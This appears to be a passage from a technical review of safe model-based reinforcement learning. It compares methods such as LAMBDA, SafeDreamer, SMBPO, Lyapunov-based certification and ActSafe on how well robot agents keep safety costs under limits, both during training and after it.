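LAMBDA was the only method to stay within the limit in all six tasks. Its average reward was 1.53, compared with 0.70 for CPO, 0.11 for TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty and −0.01 for PPO with one. The Doggo result inflates LAMBDA's average, because unconstrained PPO had barely learned to walk there and earned about 1.1 points, while LAMBDA earned 5.9. Over the other five tasks, LAMBDA averaged 0.75 and CPO 0.98, though CPO broke the limit in every task. The two Lagrangian methods averaged 0.38 and 0.17.

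As and colleagues compared the methods after one or two million steps, depending on the task. The older algorithms normally train for ten million steps, or a hundred million with the Doggo robot, so part of LAMBDA's lead comes from learning faster rather than reaching a better final policy. LAMBDA learns from fewer steps but takes a long time to process them. It needed about 18 hours to process a million steps, which would take the Point robot about half an hour in real life.

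LAMBDA hardly learned the Push task, because the box hides the goal from the camera while the robot pushes it. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

As and colleagues also tested two parts of the method by replacing them. In one experiment, they kept the world model but replaced the trained policy with Liu and colleagues' planner, which did considerably worse. They attribute this to the lack of a critic. When no goal was in view, the planner failed to find one, whereas LAMBDA's policy typically turned on the spot until a goal appeared. In the other experiment, they averaged the five models' estimates instead of taking the highest ones. The resulting policies were less safe and collected less reward, and the agent failed altogether in the Button task.

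### Getting the cost estimate right

LAMBDA updates the multiplier λ from imagined cost, so λ stays too low if all five models fail to predict a danger. Two other methods from 2022 dealt with errors in the imagined cost.

In *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, Jayant and Bhatnagar introduced MBPPO-Lag, which combines PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and an ensemble of dynamics models. The method keeps its imagined trajectories short to limit the build-up of errors. But a trajectory a tenth as long as an episode includes only about a tenth of the cost, so comparing it with the full limit would make almost any policy look safe. Reducing the limit in the same proportion, from 18 to 1.8 in their experiments, still led to violations because the model's predictions were also wrong. They therefore tightened the limit further by multiplying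 it by an adjustable factor β. When β was too small, the robot lost much of its reward.

On Goal tasks with Point and Car, MBPPO-Lag reached the same reward as the model-free version in 450,000 steps instead of about two million, with about 60% fewer violations during training. Jayant and Bhatnagar also noticed a drawback: an agent that avoids danger sees less of its environment, so its model learns from narrower data. They found this effect strongest with Doggo.

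In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) instead set λ from the actual cost of each training episode. Their method, Safe SLAC, uses a world model only to compress camera images into latent states. Its policy and critics learn from recorded experience, not imagined trajectories. At first, Hogewind and colleagues also set λ from the cost critic's estimates, but these were so biased that the agent never learned a safe policy. Switching to actual costs solved the problem.

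Of the six tasks used to test LAMBDA, Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA on the easier Point Goal task and with the Car. On the harder Point Goal task, it needed about 40% more experience to match LAMBDA, but kept improving after LAMBDA plateaued. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the plateau to LAMBDA's pessimism, which is consistent with its cost return of 9.1 on that task, well below the limit of 25. Safe SLAC also trained faster, taking about 10 hours for a million steps, compared with LAMBDA's 13 on the same hardware.

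Safe SLAC ended slightly over the cost limit with Doggo. Tripling the learning rate of λ lowered both the cost and the reward, so this method also depended on how quickly λ adjusts. Huang and colleagues later pointed out that LAMBDA, MBPPO-Lag and Safe SLAC all failed to reach nearly zero cost in several environments.

### Penalising the point of no return

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) allow no violations and use a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier. A violation can become unavoidable several steps before it happens, as when a car is travelling too fast to stop before hitting someone. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. The designer specifies only the violations, since identifying irrecoverable states would require knowing the dynamics.

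Their algorithm, SMBPO, treats a violation as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of −C at every step from then on. For this to keep the agent out of irrecoverable states as well, C must be large enough:

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step, and H* is the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation.

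The condition comes from comparing the best possible reckless choice with the worst possible safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most r_max for H* steps and then loses C at every step forever. After a safe action, it can remain safe forever and earn at least r_min per step. The penalty has to make the reckless total smaller. Both totals contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), and cancelling it leaves

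$$(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max}\;-\;\gamma^{H^*}\,C\;<\;r_{\min}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the reckless agent can collect at most 9.6 in discounted reward before the accident. The discounted penalties afterwards total 90.4 × C, so C must exceed about 0.11. If an agent could delay an unavoidable accident for 100 steps, it would collect more reward first and discounting would shrink the penalties, so C would have to exceed 1.73.

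Ray and colleagues had argued that nobody can work out the right penalty before training. SMBPO avoids this problem because its penalty, C, only has to be large enough to outweigh any reward, not to balance reward against an acceptable amount of harm. In theory, a larger C is equally correct. In practice, it led to fewer violations but slower learning.

The proof covers only environments without randomness. When the agent has to learn the dynamics, the proof also requires that the model predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent plan for the worst of them. The implemented algorithm instead simulates ten steps at a time with an ensemble of networks and averages over their predictions, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

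Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. SMBPO earned at least as much reward as several model-free safety methods, with far fewer violations. Its advantage was that it could classify an imagined fall as a violation before the robot had ever fallen, whereas the model-free methods mostly had to learn this from actual falls.

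### Safe only at the end

LAMBDA's finished policy kept costs under 25, but during training its cost rate exceeded the equivalent limit of 0.025 in five of the six tasks. The rate averaged 0.036 across all six, or 36 unsafe steps per episode. Scaled to unconstrained PPO, it was 0.47, slightly worse than the 0.40 and 0.41 of the two Lagrangian methods. LAMBDA's fast learning still reduced the total number of unsafe steps. In the Goal tasks with Point and Car, its million training steps included 34,000 to 43,000 unsafe ones, whereas ten million steps at the limit would include 250,000.

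Yarden As and colleagues acknowledge that LAMBDA satisfies its constraints only at the end of training. They suggest telling the agent in advance which states are costly, so that it could learn to avoid them using only imagined experience. SMBPO's agent was given this information and still had accidents in the real environment during training.

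## How does SafeDreamer work, and how far did it reduce costs?

LAMBDA's trained policies kept the average cost per episode under the usual limit of 25. Huang and colleagues designed SafeDreamer to bring the cost close to zero while the robot still did its task. They posted the paper in 2023 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Later papers on world models and safety costs often use it as their reference point.

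SafeDreamer adds a cost model and a cost critic to DreamerV3's world model. Its three versions use the same predictions in different ways. In their names, OSRP stands for online safety-reward planning, BSRP for background safety-reward planning, and "Lag" for Lagrangian.

| Version | How it chooses actions | How it limits cost |
|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Plans before every action | Rejects plans whose predicted cost is over the limit |
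| OSRP-Lag | Plans before every action | Does the same, and charges a price for long-term cost |
| BSRP-Lag | Follows a trained policy | Charges a price for cost while training the policy |

### Planning with two estimates of cost

OSRP plans with Wen and Topcu's constrained cross-entropy method. Before each action, it draws 500 action sequences from a normal distribution and 25 from a trained actor, and runs each one through the world model for 15 steps. It does this six times, for a total of 3,150 sequences per action. Huang and colleagues train the actor for reward and variety and ignore cost to avoid an overly conservative policy, so the planner has to use its cost limit to filter out dangerous sequences from the actor.

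To apply the limit, the planner adds up the cost model's predictions over the plan and scales the total to the length of an episode:

$$\hat J=\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,\hat c_t \;<\; b.$$

Here ĉ_t is the predicted cost of step t, H is the 15-step horizon, L is the number of steps in an episode and b is the cost limit.

The formula leaves out the cost critic, although the critic exists to estimate what happens after the fifteenth step. SafeDreamer does compute a second estimate that includes it, working backwards from the end of the plan:

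$$\hat C_t=\hat c_t+\gamma\big[(1-w)\,V^C(s_{t+1})+w\,\hat C_{t+1}\big], \qquad \hat C_H=V^C(s_H), \qquad w=0.95.$$

V^C is the critic's estimate of future cost, and w sets how much weight the imagined steps get relative to the critic.

Huang and colleagues kept this second estimate out of the limit test because they expected errors in the critic. The cost model only classifies whether the current step is unsafe, whereas the critic predicts a long sum in which most terms are zero and the rest occur in clusters. SafeDreamer makes the critic easier to train by using the logarithm of one plus the cost, so that a total of 1 becomes 0.7 and a total of 100 becomes 4.6. This keeps a few episodes with very high costs from dominating the training, but it doesn't make rare costs more frequent.

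A critic also estimates the cost of following the current policy, and that policy is dangerous at the start of training. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, tried the constrained cross-entropy method with a different world model and used a critic's estimates when checking plans against the cost limit. The early estimates were so high that almost no plan passed. The agent explored little, and its reward began to rise only after the estimates had fallen below the limit.

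Scaling up the next 15 steps avoids this, but it assumes the rest of the episode will resemble them, so it ignores any danger beyond the horizon. Latyshev and colleagues also tested a planner without the critic and found that it could detect danger too late. It stayed safe only under an extremely low limit, and it then earned little reward. Their planner looked only three steps ahead, so the problem should be milder for SafeDreamer, which looks 15 steps ahead.

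OSRP-Lag brings the critic back for this reason. Its planner still uses the scaled cost to decide which plans are acceptable, but when enough plans pass, it ranks them by predicted reward minus λ times the second estimate of cost. In an invented example, two plans are within the limit. The first has a reward of 10 but leads towards a crowded corner, so its long-term cost is 6. The second has a reward of 8 and a long-term cost of 1. OSRP would choose the first. With λ at 0.5, OSRP-Lag would choose the second, because it scores 7.5 and the first scores 7. Since the critic only affects how acceptable plans are ranked, its mistakes can't make an unacceptable plan acceptable.

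A PID controller like the one Stooke and colleagues designed sets λ, the weight on safety costs, from the actual cost of each training episode. If the robot keeps hitting things, λ rises even when the model failed to predict the collisions. SafeDreamer caps λ at 0.75, which limits how much a higher λ can compensate for a bad model.

BSRP-Lag trains a policy on 15-step imagined trajectories, using the same augmented Lagrangian as LAMBDA, and then follows that policy without the search. Like LAMBDA, it updates λ from imagined cost, so a danger missing from its model doesn't raise λ. Hogewind and colleagues had given up on setting λ from estimated costs, but the approach evidently worked in BSRP-Lag.

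### What a limit of 2 allows

Huang and colleagues aimed for zero cost but set the limit at 2 per episode, mostly to allow for noise in the cost model, which predicts small positive costs even in safe states. With a limit of zero, those predictions would put every plan over the limit. The planner would then rank plans by cost alone and give no credit for moving the robot anywhere.

In an episode of 1,000 simulator steps, a cost limit of 2 allows an average cost of only 0.002 per step. SafeDreamer repeats each action for four simulator steps, so an episode contains 250 decisions and a 15-step plan covers 60 simulator steps. If each predicted cost is the total for four simulator steps, the right value of L is 250, and a plan may have a predicted cost of 0.008 per decision, or 0.12 in total. These figures ignore the discount, which changes them by about 2%.

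If L were set to 1,000 without allowing for the repeated actions, the same plan would be allowed a predicted cost of only 0.03. That limit would be equivalent to a cost of 0.5 per episode, four times as strict as intended. This mistake is easy to make when moving code between projects. For example, OmniSafe, a library for safe reinforcement learning, has a planner based on the robust cross-entropy method that uses a fixed episode length of 1,000.

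A plan with one certain contact has a scaled cost of about 17 or 67, depending on the calculation, which is far over the limit. A 12% chance of one unit of cost would just reach the limit in the first case, and a 3% chance would in the second. If the cost model wrongly predicted a cost of 0.01 at every decision on an empty floor, the scaled cost would be 2.5 or 10, and the planner would reject a safe plan.

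The same limit also means something slightly different in BSRP-Lag, which compares it with a discounted sum of costs over an indefinite future. At a discount factor of 0.997, a steady cost adds up to 333 times its value per decision, so a limit of 2 allows a cost of 0.006 per decision, or 1.5 over an episode of 250 decisions.

Huang and colleagues tested BSRP-Lag with several cost limits on the two Goal tasks for the Point robot. Lower limits brought the final cost closer to zero on both tasks. On the easier task, where they trained for eight million steps, lower limits also tended to reduce the reward.

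### Results on five camera tasks

The main experiments used five tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Four used the Point robot, on both levels of Goal and the easier levels of Push and Button, and the fifth used the Car robot on the easier level of Goal. The agents received only 64-by-64-pixel camera images. Huang and colleagues trained them for two million steps, repeated the training five times, and averaged the cost and reward over ten evaluation episodes.

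SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. An earlier version of the paper reported a 90.5% reduction on a slightly different set of tasks. On the easier Goal and Push tasks with the Point robot, SafeDreamer also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost. By contrast, the agents in the original Safety Gym experiments gave up most of their reward to stay under a cost limit of 25.

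It is hard to tell which part of SafeDreamer reduced costs. Huang and colleagues say that errors in the world models of LAMBDA and Safe SLAC kept those methods from reducing costs further. But SafeDreamer was also built on the third version of Dreamer, which handles signals of very different sizes much better than the first version, which LAMBDA used. Two versions of SafeDreamer also added a planner. The overall reduction in cost reflects all of these changes, so it doesn't measure the value of planning.

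A comparison with a perfect model better shows what the cost critic contributes. Huang and colleagues ran the constrained cross-entropy method inside the simulator itself, so its predictions had no errors. The method used the same 15-step horizon but had no cost critic. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, it reached nearly zero cost with a high reward. It struggled to stay safe on the harder Goal task and the Button task, which have denser or moving obstacles.

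SafeDreamer attributes the simulator-based planner's failures to its lack of a critic. This is plausible, since OSRP-Lag's critic lets it account for outcomes beyond the planning horizon. However, the simulator ran so slowly that the planner tried only 150 sequences per round, compared with SafeDreamer's 525, so the smaller search may have caused some of the failures.

The multiplier's benefit was clearest during training. In the earlier version's experiments, OSRP-Lag's cost rate was 33.3% lower than OSRP's and 30.4% lower than BSRP-Lag's. The gap with OSRP is consistent with the multiplier's purpose, which was to account for hazards beyond the planning horizon. The gap with BSRP-Lag may arise because checking each plan before acting catches some of the trained policy's mistakes, but the two methods also set λ differently.

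Huang and colleagues gave the robots a rear camera as well as a front one, so the planners had more information than in the original Safety Gym. With only a front camera, a robot might back into a vase it had just passed. The competing methods received the same views. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose later method, *PIGDreamer*, also combines DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty, argue that agents with only a partial view of their surroundings tend to underestimate risk.

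### Racing and driving

Huang and colleagues also tested BSRP-Lag, the version without a planner, on three driving tasks. Car-Racing is seen from above, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 per step for any skidding wheel. In FormulaOne, the driver has a first-person view and must avoid barriers and fences. In MetaDrive, the car must drive through traffic to its destination, and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it hits something or leaves the road.

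| Task | Agent | Cost return | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 0.04 | Reward 763.1 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 580.1 | Reward 775.1 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 0.43 | Reward 25.3 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 56.4 | Reward 32.2 |
| MetaDrive | SafeDreamer | 2.2 | Arrived in 100% of tests |
| MetaDrive | PPO with a penalty in its reward | 14.1 | Arrived in 72% of tests |

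In Car-Racing, SafeDreamer eliminated almost all skidding after 200,000 steps and lost less than 2% of the reward. Skidding evidently did little to help the car go faster. In FormulaOne, which was harder, SafeDreamer took 1.5 million steps to reach nearly zero cost and earned 21% less reward than DreamerV3.

DreamerV3 was not trained to avoid skids or barriers, so these comparisons show how much difference the constraint made, not whether SafeDreamer drives better than other constrained methods. The results also show that BSRP-Lag can reach very low costs without online search, at least on tasks like these.

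Of the three, only MetaDrive still had a cost above the usual limit. The trained car had learned to wait when traffic ahead was dense and to go on when it thinned out. It arrived in all ten tests, but its average cost of 2.2 means it still spent about two steps per trip in a collision or off the road. The tests also used the road it had trained on, with the other vehicles in new positions. The perfect score is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears in the table, because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of a quarter.

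### Conditions behind the comparison

The 94.3% reduction depends partly on the cost limit set for the other methods. Huang and colleagues reran the baselines with a limit of 2, because comparing methods with limits of 2 and 25 would have been unfair. They also gave the model-free baselines larger networks, with four hidden layers of 512 units instead of two layers of 64. These precautions were sensible, but researchers had developed most of the older methods for a limit of 25, and a lower limit can stop such methods from learning.

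Latyshev and colleagues trained PPO with a Lagrangian penalty on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for five million steps each, at cost limits of 25 and 2. Lowering the limit to 2 reduced the reward in six tasks, and in the seventh the robot earned nothing at either limit. It also raised the cost in three tasks. In the Button task, the reward fell from 3.7 to 0.2 and the cost rose from 33.6 to 43.7. The only agents that got their cost down to 2 were Doggo and the four-legged Ant, which had hardly learned to do the task.

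SafeDreamer can meet a cost limit of 2, so the older methods' results at that limit are real failures. Those results would be a poor guide to how the older methods perform at a limit of 25.

Huang and colleagues gave SafeDreamer more help on tasks where the agent receives sensor readings instead of images. They calculated the cost from the observations that the world model reconstructed, instead of using the cost model's output. For example, if the model predicts that the nearest hazard will be 10 cm away, a rule written by the designer can determine whether the robot will be inside it. To make the model easier to learn, they also changed how the readings represent the state. The low costs on these tasks are good evidence that the learned dynamics work, but not that the agent can learn to recognise harm from examples.

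This may be one reason why SafeDreamer did less well when another group tested it. Latyshev and colleagues ran it on their seven tasks with sensor readings instead of images. Its final cost was zero in four of them and 0.3 in a fifth, but 7.3 on Push and 10.3 on the easier Goal task with the Point robot. The reward was low throughout. With the Car, SafeDreamer's reward was 6.6, compared with 34.8 for an agent that ignored cost. It learned almost nothing with Doggo or the Ant. Latyshev and colleagues attribute the Ant's failure to episodes that can end before the 16 steps SafeDreamer needs to start collecting data.

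The researchers who reran SafeDreamer were comparing it with their own method, and they may have spent less effort tuning it. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend adjusting the multiplier's settings for new tasks. Still, the rerun shows that the algorithm does not guarantee nearly zero cost, and that some of the zero-cost results came from robots that barely moved towards their goals.

### The cost of training

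SafeDreamer's very low costs apply only to the finished policy. The agent begins by collecting data with random actions, and it has to learn what is dangerous from its own accidents. Huang and colleagues describe its behaviour as safe from the beginning of training, but in the rerun the cost averaged between 7 and 26 per 1,000 steps over five million training steps, depending on the task, for a total of between 35,500 and 130,000 per training run.

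On the easier Goal task with the Car, the finished policy had a cost of zero, but the cost during training averaged 12.7 per 1,000 steps. That hardly matters in a simulator, but it would be unacceptable with a real car. The average would stay high even if most of the accidents happened early in training.

SafeDreamer also has to be trained separately for each task, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of resources. They suggest training one world model in advance on recorded data from many tasks, which might make exploring a new task safer. Huang's *Model Card for SafeDreamer* describes a release of more than 80 trained agents for 20 tasks, which took about 50,000 hours on graphics processors. Huang warns that, without further training, these agents will probably not work well on tasks they haven't seen.

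### What the cost model depends on

Huang and colleagues changed parts of the world model to see which ones kept costs down. In the most informative test, they removed the objective that trains the model to reconstruct camera images. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, the reward then rose more slowly and the cost did not fall.

This makes sense if unsafe steps are too rare for the model to learn from them what matters in an image. With reconstruction, the latent state includes even hazards and vases the robot has never touched, so the cost model can learn from a few collisions which of them are dangerous. Without reconstruction, the latent state may lose information about an obstacle before the cost model has learned that the obstacle is dangerous.

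By contrast, when Latyshev and colleagues added a decoder to their own world model, which normally has none, safety did not improve and reward fell considerably. However, their agents received lidar readings, while SafeDreamer's received images. A lidar reading already contains the distances to obstacles, so there is less to gain from reconstructing it. Their model also learned its latent state partly by predicting long-term reward and cost. Together, the two results suggest that reconstruction helps when dangerous objects are hard to find in the raw observation. They don't show that every safe world model needs a decoder.

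SafeDreamer's latent state normally describes each observation with 48 variables, each of which can take 48 values. On the harder Goal task, which has more objects to track, larger latent states led to larger reductions in cost.

The last test varied how heavily unsafe steps counted when training the cost model. Giving them more weight seemed to reduce the cost faster on both Goal tasks with the Point robot. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the extra weight offsets the shortage of unsafe examples, and they recommend choosing the weight separately for each environment. However, giving rare unsafe steps more weight may also make the model predict more cost in safe places, and with a cost limit of 2, the planner can tolerate very few such errors.

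## Can an agent stay within its limits while it is still learning?

SafeDreamer and LAMBDA keep safety costs low only after many accidents in training. A robot that learns among people or expensive equipment has to stay within its limits from the start, so it can't learn what is dangerous by trying it. It needs a safe starting point, such as a cautious policy or a region where a simple controller works, and has to build on it while staying safe. The earliest methods that guarantee safety during learning use Lyapunov functions, an idea from control theory.

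### A quantity that always falls

A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction. If someone lets go of it, it can't climb higher than the point of release, and it ends up at the bottom. A Lyapunov function plays the part of energy for other systems. It gives every state x a number v(x), which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. With the goal at x = 0 and true dynamics f, the condition on a policy π is

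$$v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < v(x) \quad \text{for every } x\neq 0 \text{ with } v(x)\le c.$$

If this holds, and the dynamics are reasonably smooth, a system that starts where v(x) ≤ c never leaves that region, called a region of attraction, and eventually approaches the goal. Because the condition covers only a single step, engineers can establish this for all future time without predicting long trajectories.

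Safety here means staying inside a region, with no cost limit. This definition suits a balancing robot, which falls over if it leaves the region.

### Certifying a region from data

The condition refers to the true dynamics, which a learning agent doesn't know. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, showed how to check it with a learned model. The designer supplies a rough physical model, a Lyapunov function, and a first policy that works close to the goal. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

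1. It fits a Gaussian process to the errors of the rough model. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction μ for the next state and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements and larger elsewhere. The method assumes that the true next state is always within βσ of the prediction.
2. It calculates the highest value that v could have after the next step.
3. It checks on a grid of states that this worst case is lower than the present value of v.
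4. It finds the largest c for which every grid point with v(x) ≤ c passes. These states form the certified region.
5. Within that region, the agent tries the action whose result is most uncertain, provided that even the worst case keeps it inside. It adds the measurement to its data and updates the policy.

The check in the third step is

$$v(\mu(x,u)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u) \;<\; v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau, \qquad u=\pi(x).$$

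L_v is the steepest slope of v, so the left side is the worst case. The last term is a margin for states between grid points. It multiplies τ, the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, by a limit on how quickly the change in v can vary across states.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot moves along a line and its distance from the goal in metres serves as the Lyapunov function. The model predicts that the policy will cut the distance by a fifth at each step. The designer knows that the policy works within 0.5 m of the goal, and the robot has taken measurements there. The uncertainty βσ is 5 cm at 0.5 m and grows by 3 cm for every 10 cm beyond that. The margin for the grid is 2 cm.

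| Distance now | Predicted next distance | Worst case must be below | Worst case at first | Worst case with more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.57 |
| 1.8 | 1.44 | 1.78 | 1.88 | 1.79 |

At first, the certified region ends just short of 0.8 m. At 0.9 m the robot would probably move closer to the goal, but the worst case misses the threshold by 1 cm. The robot then takes measurements throughout the region, which reduces the uncertainty to 5 cm out to 0.8 m. The certified region now extends to almost 1.7 m, although the robot has never been beyond 0.8 m.

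The method depends heavily on its uncertainty estimates for places the robot hasn't visited. At 1.6 m, the calculation allows for an error of 29 cm. If the floor slopes there and the robot would slide to 1.65 m, the error is 37 cm and the certificate is wrong.

### The pendulum and the grid

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the system out of the region of attraction. With enough data, an idealised version of the algorithm also finds nearly the largest region that the given Lyapunov function can certify.

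They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to keep upright. The motor was too weak to bring the pendulum back once it leaned too far. The rough model had the wrong mass and no friction, so the first policy worked only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown, a neural-network policy controlled the pendulum much better than the first policy, and the pendulum had never fallen.

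This version gave up the guarantee of full exploration. It also set β to 2, because the value from the theory was too conservative. With that setting, the bound holds with high probability for each state separately instead of for all states at once. If each of 50 independent predictions had a 95% chance of being within its bound, all 50 would be within their bounds with a probability of only about 8%. Errors at neighbouring states are not independent, so the real probability should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

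The grid prevents the method from scaling to complex robots. A pendulum has two state variables, its angle and its speed, so a grid with 100 values of each has 10,000 points. Doggo has 12 joints, and an equally fine grid over their angles and speeds would need 10⁴⁸ points. Wendl and colleagues add that someone must reset the system at every time step, because the method chooses which state to measure next.

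*Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation* (Fan and Li, 2019) uses a learned estimate of future safety cost as the Lyapunov function, and a Gaussian process to track how that estimate changes from step to step. Fan and Li report that a simulated robot fell far less often while learning to walk. However, a learned estimate is only a candidate Lyapunov function, since it may not decrease along every trajectory.

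### A Lyapunov function for a cost limit

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used Lyapunov functions for a different purpose. Theirs doesn't keep the state inside a region. It keeps the expected cost of a CMDP under its limit b, through a function L that satisfies

$$c(x)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[L(x')\big]\le L(x), \qquad L(x_0)\le b,$$

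where x′ is the next state and x₀ the first, and L is zero when the episode ends. L(x) works like the budget that remains at state x. The cost of the present step plus the expected budget at the next state may not exceed the present budget. When these inequalities are added up over an episode, the intermediate budgets cancel, and the expected total cost is at most L(x₀), which is within the limit.

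To construct L, the method needs a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, and the baseline has an expected cost of 2 over episodes that average 30 steps. The unused 3 units allow an extra 0.1 per step. L(x) is then the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.1 for each expected remaining step, so L is 5 at the start. At each state, a new policy may use 0.1 more of the budget than the baseline's choice would. If a shortcut would use 0.4 more, the policy may take it a quarter of the time. The new policy then becomes the baseline, and the calculation starts again. Every policy in the sequence meets the limit, and none has a lower expected reward than the one before it.

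Chow and colleagues tested this on a grid of 625 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal and incurred a cost of 1 for each step on an obstacle. When the dynamics were known, their policy-iteration method stayed within the limit at every density of obstacles and performed well. Lagrangian methods came close to the best possible return in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser.

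In a second set of tests, the agents learned with neural networks and started from a random policy, so they lacked the safe baseline that the proof requires. Once the Lyapunov agents had found a safe policy, all their later policies stayed safe, whereas the Lagrangian agents were more likely to break the limit during training. The method was designed for choosing among a few discrete actions. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends it to continuous actions, which most robots need.

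### Never leaving without a way back

A planning agent can avoid the grid by checking only the states on its route. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) requires every plan to end in a region already known to be safe. The designer supplies this region and a controller that can keep the system inside it. For a car on a motorway, the region might be slow driving in the middle of the lane.

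Their method, SafeMPC, uses a Gaussian process to predict, for each step of a plan, an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The plan includes corrections that stop the ellipsoids from growing too fast, as in Nath and colleagues' tubes. Every ellipsoid must satisfy the constraints, and the last one must lie entirely inside the safe region.

The agent executes the first action and searches for a new plan. If it finds none, it carries out the rest of the old plan, which leads back to the safe region, and then switches to the safe controller. It therefore always has a complete plan for returning to the safe region, which Younger's planner lacked. Koller and colleagues proved that the system satisfies all its constraints at all times with high probability, provided that the uncertainty bounds are correct.

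The length of the plan affects how much the agent can learn. In tests on a simulated pendulum, a one-step plan allowed the system to go only one step beyond the safe region. With five steps, the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the safe region, and exploration became too cautious. Four steps gave the most information. Exploration improved further when the planner made a separate plan for performance that shared only its first action with the plan for returning to the safe region.

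These experiments also set β to 2 instead of the theoretical value. The pendulum had no explicit limits on its state, so only the requirement to return kept it upright. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) added a task with explicit constraints, in which a cart balanced a pole.

Zhang (2024), in *Safe Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov Functions*, combined planning with a learned Lyapunov function. The starting point was SAVED, a method that learns from imperfect demonstrations and makes each plan end where the agent is likely to complete the task. Zhang's version, SALVED, replaces the network that estimates the remaining cost of the task with

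$$V(x)=x^{\top}\big(l\,I+N(x)^{\top}N(x)\big)\,x, \qquad l>0,$$

where N(x) is a matrix that a neural network produces. This formula guarantees that V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Training penalises any rise in V along a trajectory, but it can't guarantee that V always falls.

In four simulated tasks with a moving point, SALVED took better routes than SAVED. SAVED got stuck near the start even in a task with no obstacles, because its value estimate had false low points. These results are good evidence that the shape of V helps an agent reach its goal, but weak evidence about safety. The work was a course project on very simple robots, and its stability claim requires a bound on the model's error.

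### Exploring policies that pass the worst case

Methods for more complex robots dispense with an explicit Lyapunov function and ask whether a whole policy would meet the cost limit. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, keep a set of models that are consistent with the data so far. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost is within the limit in every one of these models. Among the safe policies, the agent first chooses the one that it expects to lead through the most uncertain states:

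$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f\in\mathcal Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_{t}\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal Q} J^C(\pi,f')\le b.$$

𝒬 is the set of plausible models and σ is the prediction's uncertainty. The formula doesn't include reward. ActSafe explores for a fixed number of episodes before pursuing reward under the same pessimistic constraint.

The agent explores first because the best policy may not count as safe at the beginning. Suppose the limit is 25 and three models predict costs of 15, 22 and 31 for a fast route. The average is below the limit, but the agent can't take the route because one prediction exceeds it. All three models predict a cost below 25 for a slower route through the same corner, so the agent may drive that one. If data from that drive change the fast route's predicted costs to 17, 19 and 22, the agent may take the fast route too.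 An agent that only pursued reward might never have driven through the corner and discovered that the fast route was safe.

A proof by As and colleagues guarantees that ActSafe meets the limit in every episode with high probability, if it starts with at least one safe policy and its uncertainty is calibrated. They also proved that it finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely. However, the number of episodes their proof of near-optimality requires grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length. Doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64, so the near-optimality guarantee has little practical use for episodes of 1,000 steps.

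ActSafe with Gaussian processes explored a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. The same algorithm without pessimism did incur safety costs, but it reached a higher reward afterwards.

For camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several Dreamer-style world models and measured uncertainty by their disagreement. Untrained networks predict danger poorly, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without having to stay within the limit. These steps are equal to 200 ordinary Safety Gym episodes and make up less than 5% of all the data. From then on, over ten runs per task with the Point robot, ActSafe broke the limit much less than LAMBDA, CPO and SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag, but it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

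In three harder tasks, the reward did not indicate where the goal was. ActSafe did far better than a version that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded the limit only once. The results suggest that uncertainty is a useful guide for exploration, but the warm-up leaves the most dangerous part of learning unsolved. A factory could run the warm-up inside a fenced area, if the data collected there resembled what the robot would encounter in its later work.

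### Handing over in time

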